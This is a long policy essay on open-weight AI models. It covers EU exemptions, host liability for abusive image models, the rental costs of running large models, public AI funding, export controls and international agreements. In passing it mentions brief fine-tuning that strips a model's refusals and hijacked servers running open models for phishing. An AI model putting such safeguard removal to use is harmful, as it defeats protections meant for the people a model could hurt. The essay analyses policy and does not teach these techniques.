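The European approach is the better of the two. It exempts ordinary open models from paperwork but ends the exemption when a model becomes capable enough to be dangerous. Its main weakness is that it judges capability by the amount of computing used to train the model. The Commission can also add smaller models, which could make up for this if officials test the models themselves. Exemptions should also cover some duties and not others. A volunteer project can reasonably skip technical documentation, but nobody should publish a model with advanced hacking ability without first testing an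 altered version of it.

### Making hosts liable

*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes dividing legal responsibility among deployers, users and platforms. Businesses that deploy modified models would be responsible for defects, people who cause foreseeable harm through large-scale misuse would face criminal and civil liability, and platforms would be liable for hosting unverified deployments.

Hosts are attractive targets for regulation because they are few, easy to find and able to remove files. They could do much more than they do now. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found that Hugging Face prohibited models depicting identifiable people without their consent but seemed to enforce the rule mainly after complaints. Civitai, a site for image models, had no such explicit ban, though it reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed for child abuse imagery. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025)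 found more than 29,000 models on the two sites by searching for terms associated with abusive imagery. That figure is a poor estimate of the number of harmful models because the search terms included "realistic" and "girl".

Removing a model from one site often fails because copies survive on another. *Monet* (2026) studied image models built for harmful services and an archive called CivArchive, which tracks copies of models after the original site has banned them. For 2,099 of these models, the archive pointed to copies on Hugging Face. The researchers found 3,820 such files there, and only about 12% of the repositories containing them carried the site's warning label for sensitive content. All the files came from 424 accounts, so a host could remove a large share of this material by investigating those accounts, without inspecting every model on its site.

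Making hosts liable for every harmful model they store would be a mistake. Suppose a host has three million models, 3,000 of which are built for abuse. An automatic scan that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag about 32,700 models, of which only 2,700 would be harmful. A host that feared a lawsuit over each one would probably delete them all, including thousands of legitimate projects whose owners can't afford to object. People who upload abusive models would move to sites in countries that don't enforce the rule.

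A host's liability should depend on what it knows and controls. A host that receives a credible report about a particular model should have to investigate promptly, remove the model if the report is right, check the uploader's other files and alert other hosts. It should be liable if it does none of this. Companies that run models for customers should have stronger duties, because they can identify their customers and monitor for abuse. They are in much the same position as the developer of a closed model, and it makes little difference to a victim that somebody else trained the weights.

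Some victims would still have nobody to sue. The product liability directive lets EU countries set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for people hurt by defective products when no liable party exists or can pay. A country could create a similar scheme for victims of anonymous misuse and fund it with a small levy on commercial developers, hosts and deployers of both open and closed AI. A blackmail victim, for example, could then be paid without identifying the blackmailer, though the levy would do little to deter blackmail.

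## Providing the computing power, data and upkeep that a download lacks

Anyone can copy a large open model's weights for free, but making good use of them takes expensive chips, engineers and often data in the user's language. A big bank can afford all of these, but a rural hospital or a small country's health ministry often can't.

### A year's bill for a large model

A model has to fit in its chips' memory to run. GLM-5.2 uses only about 39 billion of its 743 billion weights for each token, which reduces computing but not memory, because the next token may need different weights. The *GLM 5.2* guide for vLLM, an open-source program for running models, suggests a version that stores each weight in about one byte, so the weights fill roughly 743 gigabytes. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves room for the text the model is working on. The company Spheron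 charged $38.96 an hour to rent such a server in late November 2026, or about $341,000 for a full year.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and takes up 1,561 gigabytes even when stored at little more than half a byte per weight. Eight B200 chips have about 25 gigabytes too little memory to hold it, but eight of the newer B300s have enough. In November, Spheron rented out eight B300s for $53.92 an hour, a discounted spot price for spare machines that the company can take back. Hyperstack, another rental company, describes running the model on 32 older H100 chips for $64 an hour. vLLM's *Kimi K3* recommends several servers for production traffic, and two eight-chip B300 servers at Spheron's spot price would cost about $945,000 a year.

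A model with a few billion weights fits on one chip. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports a median rent of $1.60 an hour in November for chips released between 2020 and 2023.

A paid service charges by the amount of text it processes rather than by the hour. GMI Cloud counts ten outside companies that offer GLM-5.1, the version before GLM-5.2, with prices starting at $0.74 per million tokens. A hypothetical five-person security team that used 25 billion tokens a year would use as many as 250 of the longest runs in AISI's network tests.

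| Arrangement | Price | Cost for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Small model on one older chip | $1.60 an hour | $14,000 |
| GLM-5.1 through a paid service, 25 billion tokens | $0.74 per million tokens | $18,500 |
| GLM-5.2 on eight H200s | $38.96 an hour | $341,000 |
| Kimi K3 on eight B300s | $53.92 an hour (spot) | $472,000 |
| Kimi K3 on 32 H100s | $64 an hour | $561,000 |

The service is cheaper partly because it keeps its chips busy with many customers' requests. SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5 on H200*, which tested an earlier model in the series, reports a peak of 852 tokens a second per chip. At that speed, an eight-chip server running continuously would process about 215 billion tokens a year. The security team would use about 12% of that. Even a team that used all of it would pay about $1.59 per million tokens at Spheron's price, roughly twice what the service charges. Better software or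 reusing text that the model has already processed could narrow the gap.

A small team choosing on price alone should therefore use a paid service. The main reasons to run its own copy are confidentiality and protection against being cut off. If the team needs confidentiality only during a break-in, it could rent a GLM-5.2 server for ten days for about $9,350, though somebody else would still own the server. The team would have to rehearse this, and there may be no server available when it needs one. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes how hard it was to rent groups of chips in spring 2026, and IntuitionLabs found in October that several providers had raised their H100 prices. If one attack hit many organisations in the same week, they would all need servers at once.

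A ministry may need the model every day, with a spare server in case the first fails. GLM-5.2's weights are free, but two servers to run it would cost about $683,000 a year, and three engineers at an assumed $100,000 each would bring the total to $983,000. If one server can handle the work, that comes to $98 per person for a ministry with 10,000 staff and about $4,900 per person for one with 200.

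Renting fewer chips is possible but takes skill. GLM-5.3 is the same size as GLM-5.2, and Spheron reports that a more heavily compressed copy of it fits on four H200s. That would roughly halve the rent, but somebody would have to test whether the compression had made the answers worse. Updating also brings legal work, because GLM-5.3 has a custom licence instead of GLM-5.2's standard MIT licence. A ministry's lawyers should read the new licence before the engineers install the new version.

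### The case for public institutions

Costs like these are central to the argument of *Position: If open source is to win, it must go public*, a conference paper by Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026). Open-source software grew because a volunteer with an ordinary computer could use a program, improve it and send the improvement back. This cycle breaks down with large AI models, because training one takes thousands of chips and making it useful takes further training on people's questions and ratings. The company that runs the service collects these records, so a closed developer can learn from all its customers, while the many groups that run an open model rarely pool what they learn.

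Tan and colleagues compare an open model to a library of free books that has grown so large that readers need to hire a guide. The books are still a public good, but in practice they benefit only people who can pay a guide. Safety work suffers too, because testing and monitoring need steady funding that volunteers seldom have.

Open-source programmers may unintentionally be helping closed developers improve their models. Many now use closed coding assistants, and the cheapest subscriptions usually require using the provider's own software. That software can record programmers' corrections, preferences and ways of solving problems, which are valuable training material.

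Tan and colleagues propose public AI as the remedy, meaning models, computing power and institutions that serve public purposes. They want governments to pay for data, further training and running the models, as well as the initial training. They also argue that everyone should be able to build, adapt and use competitive models, and that institutions that answer to the public should host and maintain them. Companies, in their proposal, should make commitments on openness, safety and community control.

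Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that could benefit from this spending, including the Public AI Network and the Jülich supercomputing centre. Rental prices still support the paper's account of the problem, but there is less evidence that public bodies would solve it well.

### Ways of providing what is missing

| Approach | What users get | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
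| National research computing | Time on public machines for training and experiments | US National AI Research Resource | Often open mainly to well-funded universities |
| Publicly funded models | Weights, and often data and code | Apertus (Switzerland) | Usually behind the best private models |
| Publicly supported services | Answers without owning or renting chips | Public AI Inference Utility | Stops if donors or governments stop paying |
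| Shared data and tests | Material for adapting and checking models | SEA-HELM, tests for Southeast Asian languages | Hard to arrange consent and fair terms |
| Pooled international facilities | Machine time for countries without their own | International Computation and AI Network | Members have to agree on who pays and who goes first |

Apertus, the Swiss model that comes with its training data and code, appeared in 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. At one byte per weight, the larger version fits on a single H200, so it costs far less to run than GLM-5.2. People without the chips to run it can use it for free through the Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit that coordinates donated computing power from several countries.

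Earlier European projects mostly trained separate models for one or a few languages. Tan and colleagues write that this spread public computing power too thinly for any project to compete with the best. Twenty European institutions have since joined OpenEuroLLM, which has more than 10 million chip-hours on four supercomputers. At the median rents Sarı gives, $1.60 an hour for older chips and $5.45 for the newest, that time would be worth roughly $16 million to $55 million. By comparison, Stinckwich and colleagues write that training a single large language model can cost $300 million to $400 million. OpenEuroLLM has so far released small reference models, and Tan and colleagues concede that Europe's public models are unremarkable beside Qwen or Kimi.

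Public computing has done better with specialised models. In January 2026, Meta's Llama 3.1-8B had about 6 million monthly downloads on Hugging Face, while two models from non-profits, Pythia and OLMo 3-7B, had 900,000 and 170,000. But CLAP, a model that links sounds with descriptions, had 14 million. The non-profit LAION developed it using public supercomputers. Other developers can build such a model into their own products, so it doesn't have to compete with a polished chatbot.

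Shared data may be the best use of public money where companies have little reason to act. One of Stinckwich and colleagues' interviewees mentioned Pacific island languages with only a few thousand speakers, which have almost no market value. A government could pay people to record and label such a language once, and developers could use the data to train every later model. Some communities will want conditions, such as a share of any profits, and a data trust could negotiate and enforce these for them.

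### What experts told the UN University

The UN University study, which the Asian Development Bank paid for, is the fullest recent examination of what public-interest AI needs. Its findings are expert opinions from 21 interviews and 37 survey responses. Interviewees gave examples, including MapBiomas, which publishes AI tools for mapping biodiversity, and projects that quickly added local languages in Lesotho and Indonesia. But the study didn't measure the results of these or other public AI programmes. The researchers found many participants through the bank's and the UN's networks, and two interviewees worked on technology for the bank.

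Survey respondents rated unrestricted access without outside interference as the most important feature, with an average of 4.70 out of 5. They rated being free of charge lowest, at 4.03, but it mattered significantly more to people from countries less prepared to use AI. This fits the rental prices, since a poor ministry may be unable to afford a charge that is minor for a rich one.

Interviewees from richer countries tended to value open systems as a counterweight to private laboratories, while those from developing countries talked more about saving money and catching up. A Cambodian official said that AI without the Khmer language would be useless there. Another interviewee warned that people who get comfortable with an imported system may stop building their own skills.

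Interviewees also disagreed about where to start. Those from developing countries generally wanted common UN guidance that they could adapt, because writing rules from scratch is expensive. Those from richer countries preferred to start with local trials and turn the lessons into wider standards. Both approaches need people who can test a model locally. Stinckwich and colleagues recommend regional evaluation centres and training for the officials who buy AI systems.

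### Who would pay

Suppose a shared model would cost $400 million and be worth $100 million to each of ten countries. Its total value would be $1 billion, so it is worth building, but no country would spend $400 million alone to gain $100 million. If all ten split the cost equally, each pays $40 million and ends up $60 million ahead. A country that lets the other nine pay ends up $100 million ahead, since nobody can practically keep it from using the published weights. Every country therefore has a reason to wait for the others to pay, and if they all wait, the model won't be built.

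The countries could agree that nobody pays until all ten have signed. A country that refused would then lose its own $60 million gain, provided the others were really prepared to abandon the plan. They could also reward members with something outsiders can't copy, such as computing time. The weights could be free for everyone, while countries that contributed got most of the computing time and a say in which languages came next. Stinckwich and colleagues suggest that development banks and donors help pay for poorer countries' access.

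Governments are less tempted to wait for others to pay when the benefit stays within their borders. A government that buys chips for its own hospitals gets most of the value, which may be one reason countries fund national computers more readily than shared upkeep. Companies could contribute as well. Tan and colleagues point out that Meta and similar firms would benefit if governments paid to run open models. They ask governments to attach public-interest conditions to their existing AI spending rather than take money from other priorities.

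Upkeep is the hardest part to fund, because a minister gets credit for opening a supercomputer but very little for paying its engineers in the fifth year. One interviewee in the UN University study said that nobody had worked out how to maintain a truly global public good without a sovereign state behind it.

AI may also make it harder for open-source maintainers to support themselves. Stinckwich and colleagues cite an economic model by Koren and colleagues in which AI agents assemble software from open-source packages without putting users in contact with maintainers. In the model, maintainers who earn their income through that contact lose the income, and fewer people start new projects.

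### What community governance adds

An open licence lets people change their own copy of a model but gives them no say in the next version. Suppose a nurse in Cambodia notices that a model mistranslates a dose in Khmer. The nurse's hospital can fix its own copy if it has an engineer. In a well-run community project, someone would also be responsible for recording the fault, fixing it for everyone and warning other hospitals. Users could choose to share examples of the model's mistakes, which would give the project some of the feedback that closed developers get from their customers.

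Stinckwich and colleagues recommend publishing a list of who is responsible for a model's data, updates, incidents and complaints. In their survey, the importance respondents gave to citizen representation was linked with their ratings of every other part of governance. The researchers conclude that citizens are central to good governance, but the survey had only 37 respondents, and the result may only show that people who value citizen involvement tend to value the other parts too.

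Consultation can also leave communities without real influence. The study cites criticism that the nominally shared governance of MOSIP, an open-source platform for identity systems, may lack the power to prevent harm. It also describes how expanding DHIS2, an open health-information platform, to serve users worldwide can work against local needs, and how donors' priorities can outweigh those of remote communities. Community members therefore need powers such as a vote on the budget and the right to delay a release that fails in their language.

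### Whether the money would do more elsewhere

Public models probably can't keep up with the best private ones, and a security team looking for unknown flaws would be poorly served by a model that is well behind. But a clinic that needs Khmer transcripts may be better served by a modest public model if no company has made one that works. Public funders should regularly check whether such gaps remain, because a model like Sweden's GPT-SW3, which specialises in Swedish and other Scandinavian languages, loses its advantage once commercial models handle those languages well.

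Governments also have a good case for paying for access to existing models. At current prices, the $400 million that might train one large model would rent about 1,170 servers for GLM-5.2 for a year, or give 100 countries one server each for more than 11 years. For most countries, that would be much better value than training a model, but it relies on a few companies continuing to publish good models, and they can stop. Governments should therefore put most of the money into running, adapting and testing existing open models, and a smaller share into training, so that some public teams still know how to do it.

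Shared infrastructure can also fall under the control of a supplier, a government or the universities that founded it. Tan and colleagues answer that public bodies have produced GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope. These examples show that governments can build excellent technology, but the American military runs GPS, so it is a poor example of shared control. A public service also receives its users' questions, so a government could use it to monitor journalists or block a subject. Stinckwich and colleagues want contracts that protect data and let work move to another supplier's machines. Tan and colleagues would keep the organisations that run the machines separate from those under audit. Users of an open model can also take a copy and leave, but this helps only if they have somewhere else to run it.

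### Results that would show a programme works

The number of chips bought, models trained or files downloaded is a poor measure of whether anyone is better off. Stinckwich and colleagues want funders to ask for regular evidence on reach, cost, local fit, harm, maintenance and energy use before they renew support. Outsiders could easily check the results below. The numerical limits are suggestions, but a programme should set its own before it starts.

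| Aim | Good sign | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Half the machine time goes to organisations that could not afford a server | The founding universities use most of it |
| Value | A finished task costs no more than through a commercial host, or no host offers it | Users could get the same result elsewhere for less |
| Local quality | Outside testers find fewer errors in a local language than in the best commercial model | The model wins only on its developers' own tests |
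| Upkeep | Users get repairs for serious faults within 30 days, even in the fifth year | Repairs stop when the first grant ends |
| Independence | The service keeps running after a funder or supplier leaves | One departure shuts it down |

A programme without enough computing time for all its qualified applicants could choose among them by lottery. A year later, it could compare the winners with the losers, for example by counting how many serious flaws each security team had fixed. If the winners had done no better, computing power was probably not what they lacked, and the next round of funding might be better spent on engineers.

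## Fitting freely copied models into international rules

Governments can jointly fund shared models, but limiting dangerous ones is much harder because nobody can take back weights people have already saved. Governments can still influence how developers make the next model, whether they publish it, and which companies and machines people use to run it.

### What export controls can reach

An export control requires a supplier to get a licence before sending something to a foreign customer. A chip maker can comply because it knows who is buying, but a developer that posts weights on a public website doesn't know who will download them. Just Security points out that to comply, the developer would have to check identities, which would end open access, and that the controls would still do little about misuse at home.

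The United States has followed this distinction in practice. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule on exporting the weights of some advanced closed models, but exempted published weights. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May. In June 2026 it applied export controls to two Anthropic models that ran on the company's own servers. Both sets of controls therefore applied to models whose developers could still monitor their users, and neither covered published models.

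In the Lawfare analysis *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of published weights, "but only at the right chokepoints". The table lists where a government could step in, including some places that need laws other than export controls.

| Control point | What a government can do | What it misses |
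|---|---|---|
| Training chips | Restrict sales to foreign developers | Smuggled chips, other countries' chips and more efficient training |
| Rented computing power | Make data centres check their customers | Small jobs, and data centres in countries without such rules |
| The developer before release | Require tests, a delay or a licence | Developers in other countries |
| Hosts | Order them to remove a model or stop running it | Copies on private machines and foreign sites |
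| Users | Ban some uses, or bar government offices from using a model | Anyone already willing to break the law |

### Chips and rented computers

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that chip controls limit the computing power of Chinese companies. But the controls did not stop DeepSeek from developing highly competitive open-weight models, because developers have learned to do more with each chip.

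Nobody outside Moonshot knows how much the controls hindered Kimi K3, since the company has not disclosed which chips it used. *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official accused the company of using banned chips and of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. The controls may have delayed the model but did not prevent it, since Moonshot either obtained banned chips or managed without them.

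Even a small leak of chips can matter. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips in about seven months before the US Justice Department broke it up in 2025. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips. If one developer had put them all in a single cluster, and each had done 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the cluster would have reached 10^25 operations in about 54 days. EU law presumes that a model trained with that much computation carries systemic risk.

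Controls on American chips do even less to stop people who only want to run a finished model. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that within a day of Kimi K3's publication, Alibaba's cloud unit said the model worked on its own chips, and engineers had adapted it to a system built on Huawei chips.

Rented computing power may be a better place to intervene because there are fewer sites to watch. Lehdonvirta and colleagues, cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, found that only 39 countries hosted public cloud data centres and only 30 of those offered the chips AI needs. Chinese developers had been using data centres abroad to access Nvidia chips they could not import. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison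 Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the gap between major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely.

If Moonshot is right, the rule could lengthen the release lag, which a ban on downloads cannot do. It will have little effect on models already in circulation. Kimi K3 runs on a single server with eight chips, and a criminal who rents such a server looks like thousands of other customers.

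*The Open-Weight Paradox*, by an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, proposes building some of the compliance checks into chips. A chip could produce a signed record of its work, a process called attestation, and limit the computing power available to jobs without such a record. People could keep publishing weights, while inspectors watched for large, undeclared uses. The paper concedes that older chips, the scale of the task and civil liberties are obstacles. Small models that run on a laptop and the brief fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals would also escape these controls, unless the limits were so low that they interfered with ordinary computing.

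### Developers, hosts and users

A government can stop weights from becoming public only if it acts before release and has authority over the developer. Even then, an American licensing law could conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. A federal appeals court ruled in 2000 that this protection covers computer source code, but the ruling may not extend to weights, which come from training rather than from a human author. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends building speech protections into any licensing system either way. That would probably mean narrow criteria, quick decisions and a right of appeal.

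*Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026), which opposes export controls, argues that after a model is released, the companies that provide access to it are often in the best position to act. Users are the hardest to reach, but a government can decide which models its own offices use and can easily enforce that decision because it is the customer.

### American policy after Kimi K3

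American officials were considering action against Chinese AI developers well before Kimi K3. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several of them to its Entity List, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which cites Axios. By June 2026 an interagency panel had approved listing DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026).

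Adding a laboratory to the Entity List seems unlikely to block American access to its open weights, because the list mainly restricts what others may send to a company rather than what the company gives away. ChinaTechNews.com, however, writes that a listing would effectively block American access to the laboratory's technology without a licence.

Kimi K3 revived the discussion about restricting Chinese AI models in July. US officials were considering regulatory pressure, limits on government purchases and cybersecurity warnings. Even without an outright ban, these measures could discourage companies from using Chinese models. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, noted that a ban on downloadable weights could be nearly impossible to enforce. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, a week after these reports, so anyone could save a copy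 before Washington made a decision.

The politics were difficult too. Asharq Al-Awsat reported in *Trump under Pressure from All Sides over Chinese AI Surge* (2026) that many companies preferred Chinese models to stronger but more expensive American ones, while White House officials were accusing Moonshot of copying Anthropic's most powerful model. Chinese experts told the state-run Global Times that restrictions would not halt China's progress (Zhang, 2026, *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*).

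American industry campaigned against restrictions, most visibly in the open letter of 24 July. Tech Policy Press agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea but thinks the campaign went too far, because that does not mean open models should be exempt from duties to reduce foreseeable risks. In August the White House reportedly moved further toward the industry's position by leaving open-weight models out of its voluntary testing plan.

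Since then Washington has focused its pressure more on how Chinese companies make their models than on who uses them. In September three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The rule on foreign data centres followed in November.

A ban on American use of Chinese models would address only some of the risks. It could protect a company that complied from a hidden weakness in a model, but it would not stop a criminal abroad from using the same model to attack that company. It would also take a useful tool away from the company's own security team.

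### China's draft controls

China's Commerce Ministry began talks on limiting foreign access in June 2026. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) reports that the ministry also consulted chip companies.

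The ministry published a draft on 16 October that would control exports of 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes how the draft treats different kinds of access.

| Kind of access | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Technology already public through open-source releases or papers | Exempt |
| Open-source exports of controlled technology | Simplified licensing |
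| Deploying a restricted model overseas | Controlled |
| Foreign use through a website, app or programming interface | Not covered |

The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the ministry issues a final list.

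The exemption for published technology is realistic, since Beijing could not recall GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 even if it wanted to. The simplified licence matters more for future models, because even an easy licence lets officials refuse just before publication, when a refusal can still work. It is hard to predict how often they would refuse. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, after the draft appeared, so the proposal did not immediately end the release of capable models.

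In June the American government treated foreigners' use of a hosted model as an export. The Chinese draft does not cover that kind of use and focuses on the model itself. If Beijing later refused to license a model's weights, a foreign hospital might still use the model through a Chinese company's service. But it would have to send its patients' data to China, and its access could be cut off. For a hospital that chose an open model to keep its records private, waiting for another open model would be better.

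### Does restriction push use out of sight?

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues against restricting access unless governments also provide supervised alternatives. Without these, it predicts, people will turn to unofficial tools, smuggled chips and foreign providers, where nobody can check what they are doing. It also predicts that poorer countries will become more dependent on the few countries with large data centres.

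The evidence that people evade restrictions is good for chips but much weaker for models. Besides the smuggling case, the paper cites a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. That figure includes mere suspicions, and it concerns employers' bans on public tools, many of them closed services, so it doesn't show what would happen if a government restricted open weights.

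The argument also has a gap. A ban can only hide people who had been using models through a company able to monitor them, because anyone who runs a downloaded model on a private machine is already out of sight.

Suppose an open model has 100 users, of whom 80 use it through companies that monitor use and 20 run their own copies. After a ban, 50 of the 80 switch to a monitored closed service, while 30 download the model or find an unmonitored foreign host. The number of unmonitored users rises from 20 to 50. If the government had offered a cheap, supervised alternative and only 10 had left monitored services, the number would have risen to 30. The ban therefore backfires in this example, but how badly depends on how many people used monitored hosts to begin with and on whether those who leave are the dangerous ones.

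The claim about dependence is stronger. If only 30 countries have suitable public data centres, most of the others must rent from abroad or run models small enough for ordinary servers. The paper acknowledges that the cost of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024, but rightly argues that a country using a cheap foreign service still depends on it. Anthropic's foreign customers experienced this dependence in June.

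Chinese scholars have the same worry about American policy. Fudan University describes a system centred on Washington, in which other countries might need White House approval to build data centres or train advanced models. But depending on Chinese suppliers is also a risk.

This is compatible with government limits on the most dangerous models. The paper's main argument for the value of open weights to poorer countries is that those countries can run smaller versions on hardware they already have. A limit only on large models with advanced hacking ability would preserve almost all of that benefit, while a ban on every Chinese open model would remove much of it.

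### Does policy trail the spread to armed groups and criminals?

In *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in November, Lopez Conte (2026), by contrast, warns of a growing risk that open-source AI will spread among malicious non-state groups, and argues that policy has not kept pace. The work is part of a project that UNIDIR announced in *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025). UNIDIR complained there that diplomats had reduced the subject to autonomous weapons falling into the wrong hands. It planned a separate study of malicious uses of open language models, because the factors that affect the models' spread, such as data, talent and computing power, differ from those that affect the spread of armed drones.

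The evidence that policy is behind is convincing. *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) found that the main diplomatic talks on AI and security dealt almost entirely with military systems. *Artificial intelligence and international security*, from the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI, notes that the institute's yearbook has covered the regulation of autonomous weapons in every edition from 2017 to 2025. Small companies told Boulanin and colleagues that harmful uses of their technology were rarely a top priority. Many businesses that adapt open models are small, so this gap matters even if the large developers behave well.

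It is much less certain how far open models have already spread among armed groups and criminals. Over 293 days, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys studied thousands of computers running open language models and found that hackers could easily take over such computers and use them for spam, phishing or disinformation (Carrier Management, 2026). This is good evidence that the opportunity exists, but it does not show how many criminals have taken it, still less whether armed groups have.

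Pacific Forum also argues that cheap, open technology makes AI easier for non-state groups to weaponise, but its argument is about AI in general. Some well-known incidents are equally hard to attribute. Boulanin and colleagues describe a fake recording of a Slovak politician that spread just before the 2023 election. Nobody has firmly established that Russia was involved or that the recording changed the result.

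The study of commandeered computers is relevant to export controls because a criminal who takes over someone else's machine doesn't need to buy a chip, rent a server or download a model. Ordinary security on those machines would prevent some of these takeovers at very little cost, without restricting anyone's access to a model.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Policy can lag behind the spread of open models, and a clumsy restriction can also make that spread harder to see. To learn whether a restriction has this effect, a government could ask hosts to count a model's users, without identifying them, before ordering the hosts to stop running it. It could then check how many users moved to supervised alternatives. A large unexplained loss of users would support *The Open-Weight Paradox*, though some of them would have given up rather than moved elsewhere.

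### How openness affects a race

Some governments and researchers want an agreement to slow development of the most advanced AI or limit what developers may build. Open release would affect such an agreement partly by changing how far ahead the leading developer is.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term. But he thought that sharing code and scientific methods could narrow the gap between competitors around the time very advanced AI arrived. The leader might then be unable to spend time or money on safety without being overtaken.

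Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its rivals and needs four months to make a new system safe. It can do the work and still be two months ahead. If shared weights and methods have cut its lead to two months, the same work leaves it two months behind. It may then skip the work even if its managers care about safety, because they expect a less careful rival to win.

A rival with a model's weights can learn what the model can do and train it further, but doesn't get the recipe for a better successor. Bostrom also distinguished between kinds of openness, and thought that sharing safety methods and being open about goals were probably good in both the short and the long term. A developer could publish a new way of testing for dangerous behaviour and keep its strongest weights private.

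Some also argue that open weights slow the AI race, because investors have less reason to fund an expensive new model if a competitor will soon give away something similar. Truth on the Market rejects this claim that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist", arguing that it misunderstands how markets create value. Hedlin notes that some open-weight developers have struggled to raise money, which slightly supports the claim. But free competition can also push closed developers to move faster, since they have to stay ahead of the free models to have anything to sell. Without better evidence on investment, it would be unwise to count on openness to slow AI development.

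Boulanin and colleagues warn that open release of highly capable models could also affect how countries compete to develop military AI. A state that could not train such a model could adapt a released one, and its neighbours might respond.

### Enforcing a limit

A limit on new training runs is at least conceivable, because large runs need thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and a building that inspectors can visit. Inspectors would have nothing comparable to check if the limit applied to a published model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The comparison suits chips fairly well but is a poor fit for model weights, because inspectors cannot prove that a country has no copy of a file the way they can weigh uranium.

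Published weights can also make a limit on training easier to break. Suppose an agreement caps training at 10^26 operations, and somebody publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^25. A country using the smuggled cluster described earlier would need about 18 months to reach the cap from scratch. If it started from the published weights, and further training worked as well as the original, it would need only about eight weeks, which would be much easier to hide. Inspectors would have to count the operations already in the weights as well as those the country added.

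No agreement could realistically limit the world to models weaker than the best one already in circulation. Each release of a stronger model therefore raises the lowest level at which a limit could work. This gives governments that may want a limit later a reason to act before the next release, and governments that oppose limits a reason to encourage that release.

### Why excluded countries might join

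Supporters of shared models reply that an agreement among a few rich countries would not last if everyone else saw it as a way to keep them out. Countries without their own advanced models might accept limits on dangerous models if they received useful ones in return. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty includes a similar bargain, in which countries that give up nuclear weapons keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology.

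Published weights are a poor reward for joining, however, because countries that stay out get them too. Let *W* be the value of the weights to a country, *E* the value of anything that only members receive, and *C* the cost of inspections and limits. The country gains by joining if:

*W* + *E* − *C* > *W*

The weights cancel out, so the country gains only if *E* is greater than *C*. The members-only benefits could include computing time, help with testing, or early access to a closed model for the country's security teams.

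Shared weights could still help negotiations by easing the fear of exclusion that obstructs them. A country that already has a good model for its clinics and schools has less reason to suspect that a limit on dangerous models is meant to hold it back.

Hedlin makes a related argument about the United States and China. If both countries publish leading open models, a common safety standard burdens both. If the United States proposed rules for open models but had no open models strong enough to be covered, China might see the proposal as an attempt to cripple its industry. Hedlin proposes that the American government promise to pay developers for open models that meet set standards of performance and safety, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Closed developers could also charge for distillation by selling others the right to train on their models' outputs. The United States could also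 share methods for making open models safer, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

This plan is weak because equal positions don't guarantee restraint. Two governments that each fund stronger open models could just as easily compete to publish first. The funding would have to carry strict safety conditions, including for versions of the model that someone had tried to make dangerous.

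### What existing processes commit anyone to

By early December 2026 none of the main international processes had produced a binding limit on publishing model weights.

| Process | What it asks for | Position on open models |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Digital Compact (2024) | Cooperation on digital technology | Commits members to developing open AI models |
| UN General Assembly resolution (December 2024) | Attention to risks from AI | Refers to its spread to groups outside governments, without limiting releases |
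| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Rules for weapons, which experts have two years to draft | None for general-purpose models |
| China's governance proposals | International cooperation and open-source sharing | Encourage open source, without requiring it |
| Manchester Compact (planned for 2027) | Human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use | No agreed commitment yet |

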